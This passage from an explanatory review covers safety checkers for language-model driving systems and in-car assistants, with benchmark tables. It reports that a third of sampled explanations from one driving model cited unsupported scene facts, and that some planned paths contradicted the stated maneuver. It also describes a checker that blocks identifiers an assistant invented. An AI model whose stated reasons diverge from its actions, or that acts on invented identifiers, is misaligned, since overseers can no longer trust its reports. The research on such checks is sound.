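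This rule can accept a path that fails the time-to-collision test. If T is zero because of another vehicle but everything else is perfect, the path still scores 7/12, or 0.58. A stricter threshold prevents this. In a test on 34 routes, raising the threshold to 0.84 eliminated collisions, but the car failed to finish 12 routes in time, compared with 2 at the normal setting.

The following table shows what each part contributed on 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards, using a driving network called SparseDriveV2.

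| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rules | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With rules and a corrected obstacle list | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With rules, a corrected list and recovery maneuvers | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rules alone prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that rejects a path and can only brake often gets stuck. Correcting the obstacle list reduced collisions and raised the success rate. The researchers had trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, but did not measure how much of the gain came from those.

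A language model chooses one of 15 recovery maneuvers, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left, and the checker tests the resulting paths. More cars reached their destination this way, but moving around obstacles caused more collisions than stopping behind them. Success rose further when the system was given exact obstacle data, so perception errors still made the full system fail on some routes.

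The simulator paused whenever the language model chose a recovery maneuver. Claude Opus 5, the default model, typically took 4.7 seconds to respond. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results therefore don't show that the system could protect a real car during that delay.

### Whether stated facts affect the path

Some driving models write an explanation along with each planned path, such as "slow down because the light is red". A checker could compare the two, but only if the explanation is true and the path follows it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable, mostly because they cited things the camera images did not support. One mentioned a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the planned path did not match the stated maneuver. Seven of those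 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these rates may not apply to everyday driving.

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tested whether facts from one model can improve another model's driving. A vision-language model recorded facts about each scene, such as the traffic light, the vehicle ahead and the free distance. They tried using these facts with a fixed planner that proposes 32 paths. In two versions, a neural network received the facts as extra input. In another, a rule-based checker removed any path that conflicted with them, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light.

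The scores below come from a difficult benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Use of the facts | Score without facts | Score with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Network that re-ranks the paths | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Retrained part of the planner | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Rule-based checker | 41.2 | 43.6 |
| Rule-based checker with exact facts | 41.2 | 45.6 |

Removing the facts changed the re-ranking network's choice in more than a third of scenes, which shows that the network responded to them, but its driving did not improve. The rule-based checker raised the score. Any change of path might help when the planner's first choice is bad, so Jain and colleagues also tested a control that switched to the next-best path in the same scenes without using any facts. The checker beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so its advantage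 could be due to chance. With exact facts, the advantage over a similar control was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6.

Errors in the fact sheet may explain part of that difference. The model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the checker has no reason to remove a path when the model misses a light. When the checker intervened, the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of cases. A stronger version of the system scored 2.0 points lower on an easier benchmark when it used the model's free distance to limit how far the car could go, because the limit shortened many safe paths.

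SanDRA prevents a mismatch between the model's words and the car's path by translating the proposed action into a formula that the path must satisfy. If the model proposes "decelerate", the planner can search only among paths that decelerate. The proposal itself may still rest on a false description of the scene.

### Identifiers that an in-car assistant has not observed

Language models in cars also operate windows, heating and navigation. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) presents AgentGuardUtil, a checker for such an assistant. Before the assistant can use an identifier, such as loc_lux_222378 for a destination, the checker looks for it in the results of earlier searches and other tool calls. If it is not there, the checker blocks the action, so the assistant cannot act on an identifier it has invented. This resembles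 a citation lookup, except that the trusted list comes from the conversation itself.

AgentGuardUtil also uses a language model to turn the manufacturer's written policy into rules. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's 100% and the rear windows 0% and 10%, the checker determines that the two front windows must close and sends the assistant the exact commands to close them. It applies the rules to the state the car would be in after the proposed actions, so it also catches a plan that would itself open the windows too far.

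Bouchekir and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 tasks, three times each. It succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for the benchmark organizers' baseline. It completed 16 of the tasks all three times, compared with 15 for the baseline. Its success rate was highest, at 90%, on tasks where the assistant had to report that it lacked a function or some information. The rate was 50% on ambiguous requests, because no rule could determine whether the assistant should have asked the user a question. The checks raised the average time per turn from 3.2 to 19.2 seconds.
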